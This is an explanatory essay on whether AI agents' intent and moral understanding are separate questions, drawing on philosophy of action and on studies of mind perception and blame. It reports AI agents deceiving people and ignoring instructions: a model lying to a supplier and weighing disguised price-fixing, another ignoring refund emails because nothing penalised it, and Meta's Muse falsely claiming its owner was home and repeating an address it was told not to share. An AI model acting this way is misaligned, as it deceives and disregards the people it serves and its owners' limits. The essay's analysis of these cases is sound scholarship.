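# Intent and moral understanding as separate questions in judging wrongdoing by AI agents

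## What is the difference between meaning to do something and understanding that it is wrong?

When someone causes harm, people ask whether that person meant to do it and whether they understood that it was wrong. These questions are often treated as one because, in everyday life, their answers tend to go together. An adult who sets out to cheat a neighbour, for example, almost certainly knows that cheating is wrong. AI agents give us a practical reason to ask the questions separately, because a machine that can carry out a plan may not understand what is wrong with it.

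An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking several steps, using tools such as a browser or a code terminal. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the AI company had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month and told it to make a profit. According to Willison's blog post *Project Vend*, the model could take notes, search the web, message customers and control prices.

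In a hypothetical case, an online shop uses an AI agent to sell its stock, including an electric heater with faulty wiring. A buyer asks whether the heater is safe. The agent replies that it is, and she buys the heater, which later burns her. Four versions of this case have the same events and the same reply, word for word, but differ in what the agent believed about the heater and whether it understood that lying is wrong. The comparison assumes, for now, that an AI agent can believe and understand things.

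| | No grasp that lying is wrong | Grasp that lying is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the heater safe | *Mistake without moral grasp.* The agent passes on a falsehood that it takes for the truth. Had it known of the fault, it would have seen nothing wrong in hiding it. | *Mistake with moral grasp.* The agent passes on the same falsehood in good faith. Had it known of the fault, it would have recognised that hiding it was wrong. |
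| Knew of the fault and lied to close the sale | *Lie without moral grasp.* The agent treats a false answer as one more way of selling, like a discount. | *Lie with moral grasp.* The agent lies for the sale, and recognises as it does so that lying is wrong. |

An agent that believes the heater is safe does not lie, although what it tells the buyer is false. The most commonly accepted definition of a lie, which *The Definition of Lying and Deception* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Bernard Williams, is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive the hearer about its content. *Lying and Deception* reports that several philosophers dispute whether a liar must intend to deceive, but the dispute does not matter here because the agent that knows of the fault does intend to deceive. Moral understanding would not prevent the honest mistake,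 since an agent can understand perfectly well why lying is wrong and still send the false reply if it does not know about the fault.

### Meaning to do it

An agent acts with intent when it acts in order to bring something about, either as its goal or as a means to that goal. The lying agent's goal is to make the sale, and its means is to make the buyer believe something false. It therefore intends the deception too, even if it would have been just as willing to sell a sound heater honestly.

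Nothing in this requires a view about right and wrong. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave an influential account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) sets out, of the intention with which someone acts. It comes down to a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, together with a belief that this action is of that kind. The lying agent favours whatever closes the sale, and it believes that calling the heater safe will close it. That is enough for intent on Davidson's account, and it is why a lie without moral grasp is possible at all. (Davidson later accepted that he had left out intentions for the future, such as a plan nobody has started on. The heater sale does not depend on those.)

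Suppose the agent also expects the heater to burn whoever buys it. Then it has foresight of the injury, meaning that it expects the injury to result from its act but isn't aiming at it. A rough check is to ask what would make the agent's plan fail. The plan fails if the buyer disbelieves the reply and leaves, but it still succeeds if by luck the heater never burns anyone.

Moral philosophers have for centuries debated the distinction between intending harm and foreseeing it under the name of double effect, the principle that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the stock example of two bomber pilots. One kills civilians to break the enemy's resolve. The other bombs a military target, knowing that civilians nearby will die. The deaths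 may be equal in number and equally certain, but only the first pilot intends them. The second pilot is not excused just because he foresaw the deaths without intending them, since plausible versions of the principle also require the good result to be weighty enough to offset the harm and the agent to keep the harm as small as possible.

Ordinary speech uses "intentionally" more loosely. In a case that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe, a man whose job is to pump water into a house keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. He doesn't want to harm the people inside, and their deaths serve no purpose of his, but it seems right to say that he poisons them intentionally. By the same reasoning, many people would say that the lying agent hurt the buyer intentionally, even though "intent" in the narrow sense covers only the deception and not the burn.

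People may not always keep the two questions apart. Research by Joshua Knobe suggests that people are more willing to say someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. The encyclopedia's example is a runaway trolley that a bystander diverts onto a track where one workman stands. If the bystander did it to save five people, the workman's death looks like a side effect. If the bystander did it to spare a rare wildflower, many will be inclined to say that the death was intended, although it is no more useful to the bystander than in the first case. Somebody who says that the sales agent "meant to hurt her" may therefore be partly expressing how bad the lie seems.

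Both lies also depend on factual knowledge, which means knowing what one is doing and what will follow from it. An agent may have only part of this knowledge. If it lies about the heater's fault without knowing that the fault can burn someone, it intends the deception but does not foresee the injury. An agent can also have full factual knowledge and not lie, as when it tells the buyer everything and sells her the heater at a lower price. Criminal law sorts offences partly by such differences in mens rea, the mental state that a crime requires.

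### Understanding that it is wrong

In the right-hand column of the table, a "grasp" that lying is wrong can mean either moral knowledge or moral understanding. Alison Hills distinguishes the two in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Someone has moral knowledge if they know that an act is wrong, even if they don't understand why. They have moral understanding if they understand why it is wrong well enough to apply the reasons to new cases.

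Hills came to the distinction through a puzzle about taking other people's word. It seems normal to believe that a heater is faulty because a friend says so, but odder to believe that eating meat is wrong for the same reason. Yet if the friend is reliable, one would seem to gain knowledge in both cases. Hills argues that moral testimony can pass on knowledge without understanding, and that understanding matters more to being a good person.

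Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, spells out understanding as a set of abilities. Take the judgement that it is wrong to tell the buyer the heater is safe, and take as the reason that she is relying on the answer to decide whether to bring a dangerous object into her home. An agent with moral understanding accepts both the judgement and the reason. In the right circumstances it can also:

- follow someone else's explanation of why the reply is wrong;
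- explain this in its own words;
- work out from the reason alone that the reply is wrong;
- reach the matching verdict in a similar case, such as a landlord who assures a tenant that a dead smoke alarm works;
- give the right reason when it has only the verdict;
- give the right reason for the verdict about the smoke alarm.

Suppose the shop's owner has written into the agent's instructions that lying to customers is wrong, without giving a reason. If the agent can know anything, it knows that. But a customer may ask for photographs, which the rule does not mention, and the agent may have one that happens to hide the scorched plug. Hills borrows from Karen Jones the example of Peter, a man who sincerely opposes sexism and can spot glaring cases but is bad at recognising new and subtler ones. He does better to trust what the women around him tell him. He then knows that a remark was sexist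 without seeing what made it so, and he will fail to recognise the next one. Altepeter's *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes a phrase from the 2009 paper that fits Peter, who is "having access to a moral compass" but is not yet his own.

Sliwa (2017) disputes this form of the distinction. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list is too narrow. This changes little in the photograph case, since the ability to know right from wrong also has to extend beyond a single rule. Sliwa also objects that Hills cannot account for the importance of first-person experience in coming to understand morality, which matters more for machines. Hills's list does not obviously rule out moral understanding in an AI agent, but if first-person experience is indispensable, an agent could have all six abilities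 and still fall short because it lacks the capacity to feel. Psychologists call this capacity experience and distinguish it from agency, the capacity to think, plan and act.

Understanding also comes in degrees, so the two columns are the ends of a scale. *The Object of Moral Understanding* (Dishaw, 2024) describes a journalist, Anna, who must decide whether to tell her family that she is leaving for a war zone. She weighs the dishonesty of hiding it against the sleepless nights that telling them would cause, and decides to lie, which is the wrong choice in Dishaw's story. She has still understood a good deal. A sales agent could likewise give weight to the buyer's safety and to the dishonesty, and still reach the wrong answer.

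### Caring that it is wrong

An agent that knows lying is wrong may still lie because it lacks moral motivation, which means caring enough about what is right to be moved by it. Good conduct does not prove that an agent has this motivation. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one from duty and the other because honesty is good for business, and their customers could not tell the difference.

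Philosophers disagree about whether failing to act on a recognised wrong is always a failure of motivation. Dishaw imagines a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a medicine and raise the price beyond what patients can pay. The manager can explain exactly why this is wrong, but he does not see why that should count against doing it, and he goes ahead. Dishaw thinks the manager's understanding is defective as well as his motivation, and compares him with a weaker-willed manager who concludes that he should not raise the price but gives in to the money. The two differ in what they believe, because only the weaker-willed manager has inferred "I should not do it" from "this is wrong". That seems right as a description of the pair, but for sorting cases it is simpler to keep "moral understanding" for the grasp of reasons and to note separately whether the agent treated the wrong as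 a reason to stop.

Tests have produced something like the lie told with moral understanding. Andon Labs, a safety evaluation company that worked with Anthropic on the office shop, also runs AI agents in a simulated vending business. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model Claude Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered a pricing agreement with a competitor that could pass as "market stabilization". Elsewhere it falsely told a supplier that another distributor was quoting less. Andon Labs describes the model as aware that it was doing wrong. But the model's text also showed that it knew the customers were simulated, which makes the comparison less clear, because much of what makes price-fixing wrong is missing if nobody real pays the inflated price.

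A later model in the same simulation, Claude Opus 5, came closer to Kant's prudent shopkeeper. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in one run the model reasoned it could ignore customers' refund emails because it saw no clear penalty for doing so. If there had been a penalty, it might well have paid the refunds, and its conduct would have looked fair.

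### What people attribute and what the AI has

The AI's mental states are stipulated in the heater case, but no real case settles them. In real cases, whether people attribute a mental state to the AI and whether the AI has it are separate questions. An attribution is a judgement that someone or something has a mental state, and it may be true or false.

A small incident illustrates the difference. *Muse Said He Was Home*, a blog account from Chatbots Behaving Badly, reports that Meta's personal AI agent Muse was handling a Facebook Marketplace listing for the tech reviewer Matt Robb when a buyer messaged from outside his building. Muse answered "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out and did not know that anyone was coming. The message could be a lie or a mistake, because its wording does not reveal whether anything in the system registered that Robb was away. Muse later apologized and explained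 what it should have done. Robb then told it to stop giving out his address, but when he tested it with friends, it gave out the address again. The apology might lead a reader to credit Muse with moral understanding, but Hills lists explaining a wrong and getting the next case right as separate abilities. The repeat could also have a more mundane cause, such as the software failing to retain the instruction.

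*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of describing AI in human terms, applies the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, the knowledge someone has, and performance, the use they make of it on an occasion, to morality. Good answers to moral questions are performance. High ratings for a model's moral answers show how people evaluate text, but they do not establish that the model understands anything. Part of the difficulty is that one model can argue from several incompatible moral standpoints on request, so the sales agent could presumably write both a good condemnation and a good defence of its own lie.

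This is a good argument against relying on a few impressive answers, but a weaker one against relying on long and varied testing. If moral understanding consists largely of abilities, as Hills holds, then reliable success across many unfamiliar cases is the right kind of evidence for it, in machines as well as people. The overview sets a higher standard because it includes concern, which is a matter of motivation, among the things an agent could lack even when it answers well.

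An investigator of the heater sale would therefore have to ask separately whether the agent meant to deceive the buyer and whether it understood that deceiving her was wrong. The investigator would also have to distinguish what the agent actually intended and understood from what the buyer, the shop or the public believes about it. Surveys and experiments can establish those beliefs, but not what the agent knew about the wiring.

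## Does seeing a mind in something mean seeing both?

Psychologists use the term "mind perception" for attributing mental capacities to anything, whether a neighbour, a dog or a machine. If the buyer of the faulty heater decides that the sales agent has some sort of mind, she could mean that it planned to deceive her, that it understood why deceiving her was wrong, or both. The best-known measure of mind perception combines the two, and much of the later research on AI draws on that measure.

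### Agency and experience

The measure comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), which examined whether people see minds as varying only in amount or in more than one way. Its online surveys compared 13 characters. Seven were living humans: a fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a pet dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a robot that responded to people with facial expressions and babbling.

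Each survey dealt with one of 18 capacities, such as feeling pain or making plans. The respondent compared all 78 possible pairs of characters, marking which of the two had more of that capacity. From 2,399 completed surveys, including some on personal judgements such as liking, Gray and colleagues calculated each character's score on each capacity. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups measures that rise and fall together. Two factors, which they called experience and agency, accounted for 88% and 8% of the variation. Experience covered 11 capacities: hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. Agency covered the other seven, which the table lists with their loadings. Scores on a capacity follow the factor closely if the loading is near 1 and hardly at all if it is near 0.

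| Capacity | What respondents compared | Loading on agency | Loading on experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-control | Restraining desires, emotions or impulses | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Morality | Telling right from wrong and trying to do right | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Memory | Remembering things | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Emotion recognition | Understanding how others feel | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Planning | Making plans and working toward a goal | 0.82 | 0.55 |
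| Communication | Conveying thoughts or feelings | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Thought | Thinking | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The table includes both planning and morality, so a high agency score does not show whether people saw a planner, a being that understands right and wrong, or both. The individual items don't quite fit the heater case either. Planning is a general capacity, whereas intent belongs to a particular act, and none of the 18 items mentions intention. Gray and colleagues' morality item combines moral knowledge with moral motivation, so it has no obvious answer for an agent that knows lying is wrong and doesn't care.

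The choice of characters may explain part of the overlap. An adult is better than a frog at both planning and telling right from wrong. None of the 13 characters was a skilled planner without a conscience, who might have been rated high on the first capacity and low on the second.

Respondents did distinguish agency from experience. They saw much agency but little experience in God, and moderate agency but almost no capacity to feel in Kismet. They also judged which of two characters would deserve more punishment if each had caused a death, and which would be more painful to harm. Deserving punishment correlated more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22), while reluctance to harm correlated more strongly with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26). Gray and colleagues connected this to an old philosophical distinction between moral agents, who can do right or wrong, and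 moral patients, who can be wronged. On their account, agency makes something a moral agent and experience makes it a moral patient. But the agency factor includes both planning and morality, so either could explain the correlation with punishment.

### Moral typecasting

Gray and Wegner (2009), in *Moral Typecasting*, went further, arguing that people treat agent and patient as opposite roles, like thief and victim, and that casting someone in one role makes it harder to see them in the other. In one experiment, participants read that Michael was born more sensitive to pain than Jeffrey and that the two had stolen a car together. They held Jeffrey slightly more responsible. In another, participants divided pain-causing pills between pairs of people, and they gave more to Mother Teresa and the Dalai Lama than to a teacher or a radiology technician. One participant said of the Dalai Lama,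 "With all he's done, I figure he can take ..."

Several of these studies measured moral agency by asking how responsible someone was and how intentional the behaviour was. One described either an ordinary man or a man with the mental functioning of an eight-year-old. The man committed a killing and a theft on the orders of a mafia boss, and did two good deeds on the orders of a police sergeant. Answers about responsibility and intention were so closely related that Gray and Wegner averaged them into a single score. They did not ask whether the man understood that killing was wrong, although their introduction lists knowing right from wrong among the ways philosophers have defined a moral agent.

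Participants distinguished moral agency from general drive when they compared a chief executive who had worked his way up from the mail room with a nursing-home worker who was secretly a psychopath and loved hurting people. They rated the executive as more powerful, determined, daring and dominant, and the psychopath as more capable of evil. A second group, asked which of the two was more likely to fall victim to a murderer, picked the executive. The measure of moral agency here was capacity for evil, which is a poor guide to moral understanding because people dispute whether a psychopath understands what is wrong with cruelty.

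If typecasting extends to machines, we would expect people to readily blame an AI that seems unable to suffer, but the evidence is less simple.

### Does telling right from wrong belong with planning?

In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) objected to the design of the original survey, in which each respondent ranked characters on only one capacity. Matching rankings for joy and pain would show how people compare the characters, but not that they think of joy and pain as connected. Weisman and colleagues therefore had each participant rate a single entity on 40 capacities. Their first two studies used a beetle or a robot, because people disagree about what these can do. The third instead showed each participant both, and the fourth covered 21 entities, from a stapler to an adult.

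All four studies produced three factors, named body, heart and mind. Telling right from wrong loaded on the heart factor, alongside guilt, pride and self-restraint (loadings of 0.54 to 0.81). Working toward a goal loaded on the mind factor, alongside memory, sight and making choices (0.57 to 0.67). So people's answers separated a moral capacity from the capacity to work toward a goal. "Having intentions" loaded to some extent on all three factors, so intent did not clearly belong to any one of them.

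When Weisman and colleagues repeated the original survey using its original method, they again found agency and experience. They suggest that people use agency and experience to compare beings with one another, and body, heart and mind to understand what goes on inside one being. The heater buyer is trying to understand only one being, which is a reason to take the three-part structure seriously in her case.

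Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, also found three dimensions but divided them differently. Malle considered the agency factor too mixed, because memory and morality are not obviously forms of agency, and wrote several items for each kind of capacity. In the first study, 148 students each rated one of 16 agents on 28 items. Planning, deliberating and choosing grouped with values and moral obligations in a dimension that Malle named Moral and Mental Regulation. Feelings and bodily needs formed a second dimension, and perceiving, knowing, remembering and communicating formed a third. A larger study with 54 items produced similar results, and setting goals was in the same dimension as upholding values.

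The moral items formed a separate group only in Malle's last study, in which 159 people said which capacities they would *like* a home or military robot to have. They did not form one when 304 people said which capacities an adult, a toddler or a robot actually has. The difference is not very surprising, because someone can want a robot that plans the day well without wanting it to have moral opinions.

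Other research on robots has also found splits. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, which used the original 18 capacities, planning loaded on agency (0.91), but morality loaded mainly on experience (0.56). One experiment in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* found a third factor for emotion understanding and morality, which disappeared when the researchers limited the analysis to two factors. *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, however, argues that mind perception has only one dimension.

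The structure of mind perception appears to depend on which capacities researchers list, which beings people rate and how the question is worded. Weisman and colleagues separate moral capacities from planning, Malle mostly does not, and nobody has shown that either approach is right for AI agents. A researcher who wants to know whether people see moral understanding in a machine should therefore ask about it directly.

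### How people rate machines

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) had 975 people in the United States rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities on scales from 0 to 100. Each person rated half of the entities. The agency questions were about planning and self-control, and the experience questions were about pain and pleasure. For moral agency, people rated how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how much moral responsibility it would deserve for a bad outcome.

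The machines' scores for perceived agency ranged from 22 for Jennie, a robotic puppy, to 39 for Cicero, a Meta program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy. Cicero's score was close to a toddler's but far below an adult's 94. All the machines scored low on perceived experience. The Roomba vacuum cleaner scored 5 and Jennie 17, and people thought ChatGPT was about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock.

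The machines ranked differently on moral agency. A Tesla with Full Self-Driving software scored highest at 55, about the same as a chimpanzee. Cicero ranked above only the Roomba and AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, even though it was described as able to negotiate and use deceptive strategies. So the machine that people considered the best planner was among those they considered least morally responsible. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people were responding to the damage a system could do. A car can kill someone, while deception in Diplomacy is part of the game.

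Neither of the moral agency questions was about whether the entity could tell right from wrong. People might hold a car responsible for a crash without thinking it understands anything about crashes.

People assigned more moral agency to AIs that they thought could feel, whereas typecasting would suggest less. Among the AIs, each extra point of perceived agency went with 0.28 extra points of moral agency, and each extra point of perceived experience with 0.26. For the other entities, experience made almost no difference once the analysis accounted for agency. One possible explanation is that people also see minds as simply larger or smaller, as Gray and Wegner allow. Machines may start so low on that scale that any sign of feeling makes them seem more able to answer for an act. But agency and experience together explained only about 11% of the variation in moral agency.

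*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) tested whether the kind of mind a machine appears to have affects how people judge it morally. Earlier experiments had suggested that people judge machines more by outcomes and humans more by intentions. In the 2022 study, 625 British participants read about Alice, who was either a human or one of four machines, each with a different combination of high or low agency and high or low experience. They then rated nine incidents for wrongness, harm and intention. In one incident Alice unknowingly digs through a grave with an excavator, and in another she plagiarises song lyrics.

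Zhang and colleagues fitted equations that predict wrongness (*W*) from perceived harm (*H*) and perceived intention (*I*), each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- human: *W* = 0.161 + 0.204*H* + 0.372*I* + 0.226*HI*
- high-agency machine: *W* = 0.198 + 0.215*H* + 0.222*I* + 0.310*HI*
- low-agency machine: *W* = 0.198 + 0.380*H* + 0.222*I*

For a pure accident that does the greatest possible harm (*H* = 1, *I* = 0), the equations predict a wrongness of 0.37 for a human, 0.41 for a high-agency machine and 0.58 for a low-agency one. People forgave the low-agency machine least because they judged it more by the harm it did. The *HI* term, which is missing from the low-agency equation, makes intention count for more as the harm grows. Overall, the high-agency machine's equation was less than half as far from the human one as the low-agency machine's. Giving the machine a capacity to feel had no consistent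 effect.

This is good evidence that perceived agency matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of perceived planning. To check that their descriptions had worked, Zhang and colleagues measured agency with three questions, about self-restraint, memory and telling right from wrong. Participants may have judged the high-agency machine more as they would judge a human because it seemed to act on plans, or because it seemed able to tell right from wrong.

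Joo (2024) reports three studies of blame in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*. The agency questions here covered an AI's awareness of its surroundings and its ability to plan and make intentional decisions, but not morality. In the first study, 180 people read about incidents modelled on real ones, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. They divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government, giving the AI about 8% on average. People who saw more mind in the AI assigned it more responsibility, and perceived experience had a considerably larger effect than perceived agency.

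The other two studies were experiments. In one, an AI that allocated vaccines or censored news was described either without a personality or as Tay, a tall 30-year-old with a dog and a fondness for *Star Wars*. Participants rated Tay more at fault than the AI without a personality (3.0 against 2.4 on a seven-point scale), but they did not rate the humans less at fault. In the other, an AI had shown violent videos to a small child. Participants gave the AI 10% of the responsibility when it was described as Tony, a guitar player who "can make intentional decisions", and 6% when it was described as a plain algorithm. They gave the company 23% with Tony and 29% with the algorithm. Both differences in this second experiment were significant only in a one-sided test, so they are weak support for the idea that a company can shift blame by giving its AI a personality.

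Tay and Tony seemed both more agentic and more able to feel than the plain versions, so Joo's experiments can't separate the effects of agency and feeling. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them in four newer experiments with 2,702 participants, reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. They described an AI as autonomous, as sentient (able to sense and feel), as both or as neither. Describing the AI as sentient increased how much mind people saw in it more than describing it as autonomous did. It also made the AI seem more autonomous, and this effect was larger than the effect of describing it as autonomous on how sentient it seemed. So people who believe that a machine feels may also assume that it governs itself, even if nobody has told them that it does.

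Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of feeling, whereas Joo found a connection, as did Ladak and colleagues. This is possibly because the researchers asked different questions. Zhang's participants judged how wrong an act was, while those in the other two studies judged how much responsibility the machine itself should bear. Judgments of responsibility may depend more on whether the machine seems to be somebody who can be held responsible.

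### Can something that feels nothing understand why harm is wrong?

Joo suggests another reason why feeling might matter to blame: understanding and valuing other people's feelings is what allows someone to grasp what an act does to them. One can turn this into an argument that a machine without feelings could never understand why harm is wrong:

1. What makes it wrong to burn someone is largely how the burn feels to her.
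2. Understanding why it is wrong means grasping that reason, and not just being able to state it.
3. A being that has never felt anything cannot grasp how a burn feels.
4. Such a being therefore cannot understand why burning someone is wrong, although it may know that it is.

The argument fits Sliwa's point that first-person experience matters in coming to understand morality. It would also explain why people's ratings of a robot's morality sometimes group with their ratings of its feelings.

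One reply is that understanding why burns are bad may not require knowing how they feel. A being could know that people go to great lengths to avoid burns, that a burn can keep someone awake for weeks, and that the buyer never agreed to the risk. From this it could work out why it is wrong for a landlord to disable a smoke alarm, which is the kind of ability on Hills's list. People also understand wrongs they have never suffered. Someone who has never been addicted can see what is wrong with offering drugs to a recovering addict. A defender of the argument can answer that this person has at least wanted something badly and can extrapolate from that, whereas a being with no feelings has nothing to extrapolate from. The two sides disagree about whether knowing what people avoid, and why, can make up for having no feelings.

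The argument also covers fewer wrongs than it seems to. The lie about the heater would wrong the buyer even if the heater never burned her, because she relied on the answer to make a decision that was hers to make. It is hard to see why an agent would need to have felt pain to understand that. Someone who replies that decisions matter only to beings with feelings is making a further claim about what makes lying wrong, which many philosophers would reject.

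People's ordinary ideas don't rule out an unfeeling moral being either. According to *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, North Americans, including children, tend to think of God as dispassionate and all-knowing, yet moral. This view may be much less common elsewhere, and it doesn't prove such a mind is possible. Still, people who hold it cannot consistently say a machine lacks moral understanding simply because it lacks feelings.

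The argument is more convincing about moral motivation. A being that feels nothing might fully understand that the heater will hurt the buyer and still not be deterred.

None of these experiments shows that participants had the argument in mind. They may blame a machine with feelings more because they think it understands harm, or because punishing a machine seems pointless unless it can suffer.

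## How do intent and knowledge change blame?

Psychologists know more about how people blame one another than about how they blame machines. Suppose a human shop assistant, rather than an AI agent, tells the buyer that the faulty heater is safe. People who hear about this will want to know whether he knew about the fault, what he was trying to achieve and whether the heater burned her. How much each answer matters depends on whether they are deciding how wrong his act was or how harshly to punish him.

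### What "intentionally" means to ordinary people

Malle (1997), in *People's Folk Theory of Behavior*, summarises his studies with Joshua Knobe of how ordinary people tell intentional from unintentional behaviour. In one study, participants judged 20 described behaviours and agreed closely about which were intentional, whether or not the instructions defined the word. They therefore seemed to be using a concept they already had. Chandrashekar, in *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, later repeated this study with 46 and then 817 people and again found close agreement.

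When Malle and Knobe asked people what it means to do something intentionally, they reliably mentioned desire, belief, intention and awareness. A further study showed that skill also matters. Participants agreed that someone had intentionally made a penny land on heads only if there was enough evidence that he had learned how to do it. Someone who tries for heads and gets it by luck has the intention but doesn't make the penny land on heads intentionally.

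The shop assistant's lie meets all five conditions:

- desire: he wants the sale;
- belief: he thinks that calling the heater safe will bring the sale about;
- intention: he decides to call it safe;
- awareness: he knows that he is doing so;
- skill: he is good enough at this kind of talk that his success is not a fluke.

As in Davidson's account of intention, nothing on the list concerns right and wrong.

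### How people get from a harm to blame

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) built the everyday concept into the path model, an account of how blame comes about. It treats blame as a judgment about a person and wrongness as a judgment about an act. Blame also needs grounds, so people who say a colleague deserves blame are expected to explain why, though they can call something wrong without giving a reason.

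On this model, someone who learns of a bad event works through a series of questions:

1. Did something happen that violates a norm?
2. Did a person or group cause it? If not, people may feel angry or sad, but they have nobody to blame.
3. Did that person bring it about intentionally?
4. If so, what were the reasons? Self-defence or a greater good can justify an act and so reduce blame, while a selfish or vengeful goal adds to it.
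5. If not, should the person have prevented it, and could they have? Being able to prevent an event includes being able to foresee it.

People can skip steps when they already have the answers. Nobody who hears of a school shooting wonders whether the gunman meant it.

In the heater case, the assistant violated a norm by giving the false assurance. If he knew of the fault, he deceived the buyer intentionally, so people consider his reasons, such as a selfish desire to make the sale. If he believed the heater was safe, they ask instead whether he should have checked it and whether he could have found the fault. He may escape blame if he sold the heater in a sealed box, but probably not if he overlooked a label saying "returned, plug scorched".

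The lying assistant did not want the buyer to get hurt, so on a narrow view of intent he burned her unintentionally. But he had a duty to prevent the injury and could have done so with one honest sentence. The model therefore predicts a good deal of blame for the burn as well, based on his failure to prevent it rather than on intent.

Malle and colleagues tested the order of the questions by telling people about bad events and letting them ask for more information. People mostly asked about the cause first, then about whether the person had acted intentionally, and then, for intentional acts, about the reasons. The order was the same when they had only two seconds to accept or refuse each piece of information offered. In another test, participants read sentences such as "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most people take to describe an accident. Participants revised their blame more slowly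 if they then learned Eric's reasons than if they learned whether he could have prevented it. This fits the model, because reasons imply that Eric acted intentionally, so people who had assumed an accident would have to go back to the question of intent.

Not everyone accepts that people answer these questions before they assign blame. The psychologist Mark Alicke found that people saw a speeding driver as more of a cause of an accident if he was speeding to hide cocaine than to hide a present for his parents. Alicke's explanation is that people first take a dislike to the driver and then interpret the facts to fit it. Malle and colleagues reply that participants may have assumed that the man with the cocaine drove more carelessly, which Alicke did not measure. They also report four studies in which people lowered their blame after mitigating information as readily as they raised it after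 aggravating information. People who were looking for someone to blame should have resisted the mitigating information. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, Spellman's response to the model, suggests that the process may run in both directions and go through several rounds. It is therefore clearer that these questions matter to blame than that people answer them in a fixed order.

### Where moral understanding could enter

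To make a sale, two assistants each intentionally mislead a buyer by lying, but only one understands that lying is wrong. The main steps in judging blame are the same for both, so if people blame them differently, the difference must come from something other than those steps.

Malle and colleagues mention moral understanding when discussing who can count as having caused an event. To be open to blame, a person must be able to understand and remember norms and adjust their behaviour accordingly. Malle and colleagues call this moral eligibility. People withhold blame or sharply reduce it when eligibility is missing, as in infancy or some mental illnesses. Eligibility can also be partial, as with a 12-year-old who commits murder. But it is a general ability, so although its absence rules out blaming a toddler who tells the buyer that the heater is safe, the concept doesn't settle how to judge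 a competent adult who grew up among traders and never came to see anything wrong with lying to customers.

The trader's ignorance might also affect blame through his reasons for lying. Malle and colleagues include the belief that one is under threat, and may therefore harm someone in self-defence, among the beliefs that can justify an act. The trader's belief that lying is part of business seems similar because it is also a belief that the act is allowed. But unlike someone who wrongly thinks a stranger is attacking him, the trader is mistaken about the rule rather than about what another person is doing.

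One could also ask whether the trader should have learned that lying to customers is wrong, and whether he could have. The model already includes similar questions about duty and capacity, but as it stands, people ask them only after deciding that an act was unintentional. Because the trader's lie was intentional, the model makes no clear prediction about him.

### Belief, desire and outcome

The path model treats intent as a single step, but a person can believe an act will cause harm without wanting it to. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) separated belief, desire and what actually happened. The paper starts with Hal and Peter, who drive away drunk from the same bar. Hal hits a tree and Peter hits a young girl. In Massachusetts, Hal could expect a $250 fine for drunk driving, while Peter would face at least two and a half years in prison for vehicular manslaughter, although the two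 seem to have behaved equally badly.

In one of Cushman's scenarios, Jenny is taking a sculpture class and welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. She either wants to burn her partner's hand or only wants to join the metal, and she either thinks the heat will travel down to the hand or thinks it won't. The metal then burns the hand, or the partner happens to let go and isn't harmed. Combining these possibilities gives eight versions of the story, and Cushman wrote seven other stories in the same eight versions. Each participant read one version of each story and answered the same question about all of them on a seven-point scale, with 160 participants for each question. The table shows how much of the variation in the average answers each factor explained.

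| Question | Belief that harm would follow | Desire for harm | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the behaviour? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does the person deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Whether harm occurred made little difference to how wrong people thought an act was, but a considerable difference to blame and punishment. People would probably think the assistant's lie about equally wrong whether or not the heater burned the buyer, but want to punish the assistant more if it did. Belief mattered more than desire for every question, though not by much for punishment. In Cushman's example, it is wrong to serve a guest a cake you believe is poisoned, even if you don't want to hurt her. If you only hope it is poisoned and don't believe at all that it is, serving it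 isn't wrong.

In another of Cushman's experiments, Jenny's partner again lets go of the metal in time, but then picks up a different piece of hot metal and is burned. If Jenny meant to hurt her partner, her attempt was the same as before and failed in the same way. People still assigned her less blame and punishment than when nobody was burned. Cushman explains this with two mental processes. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, which clears Jenny here because she didn't cause the burn. In the other, they start from the act and consider what the person believed and wanted. If no harm occurs, there is no cause to look for, so people judge Jenny only by her state of mind.

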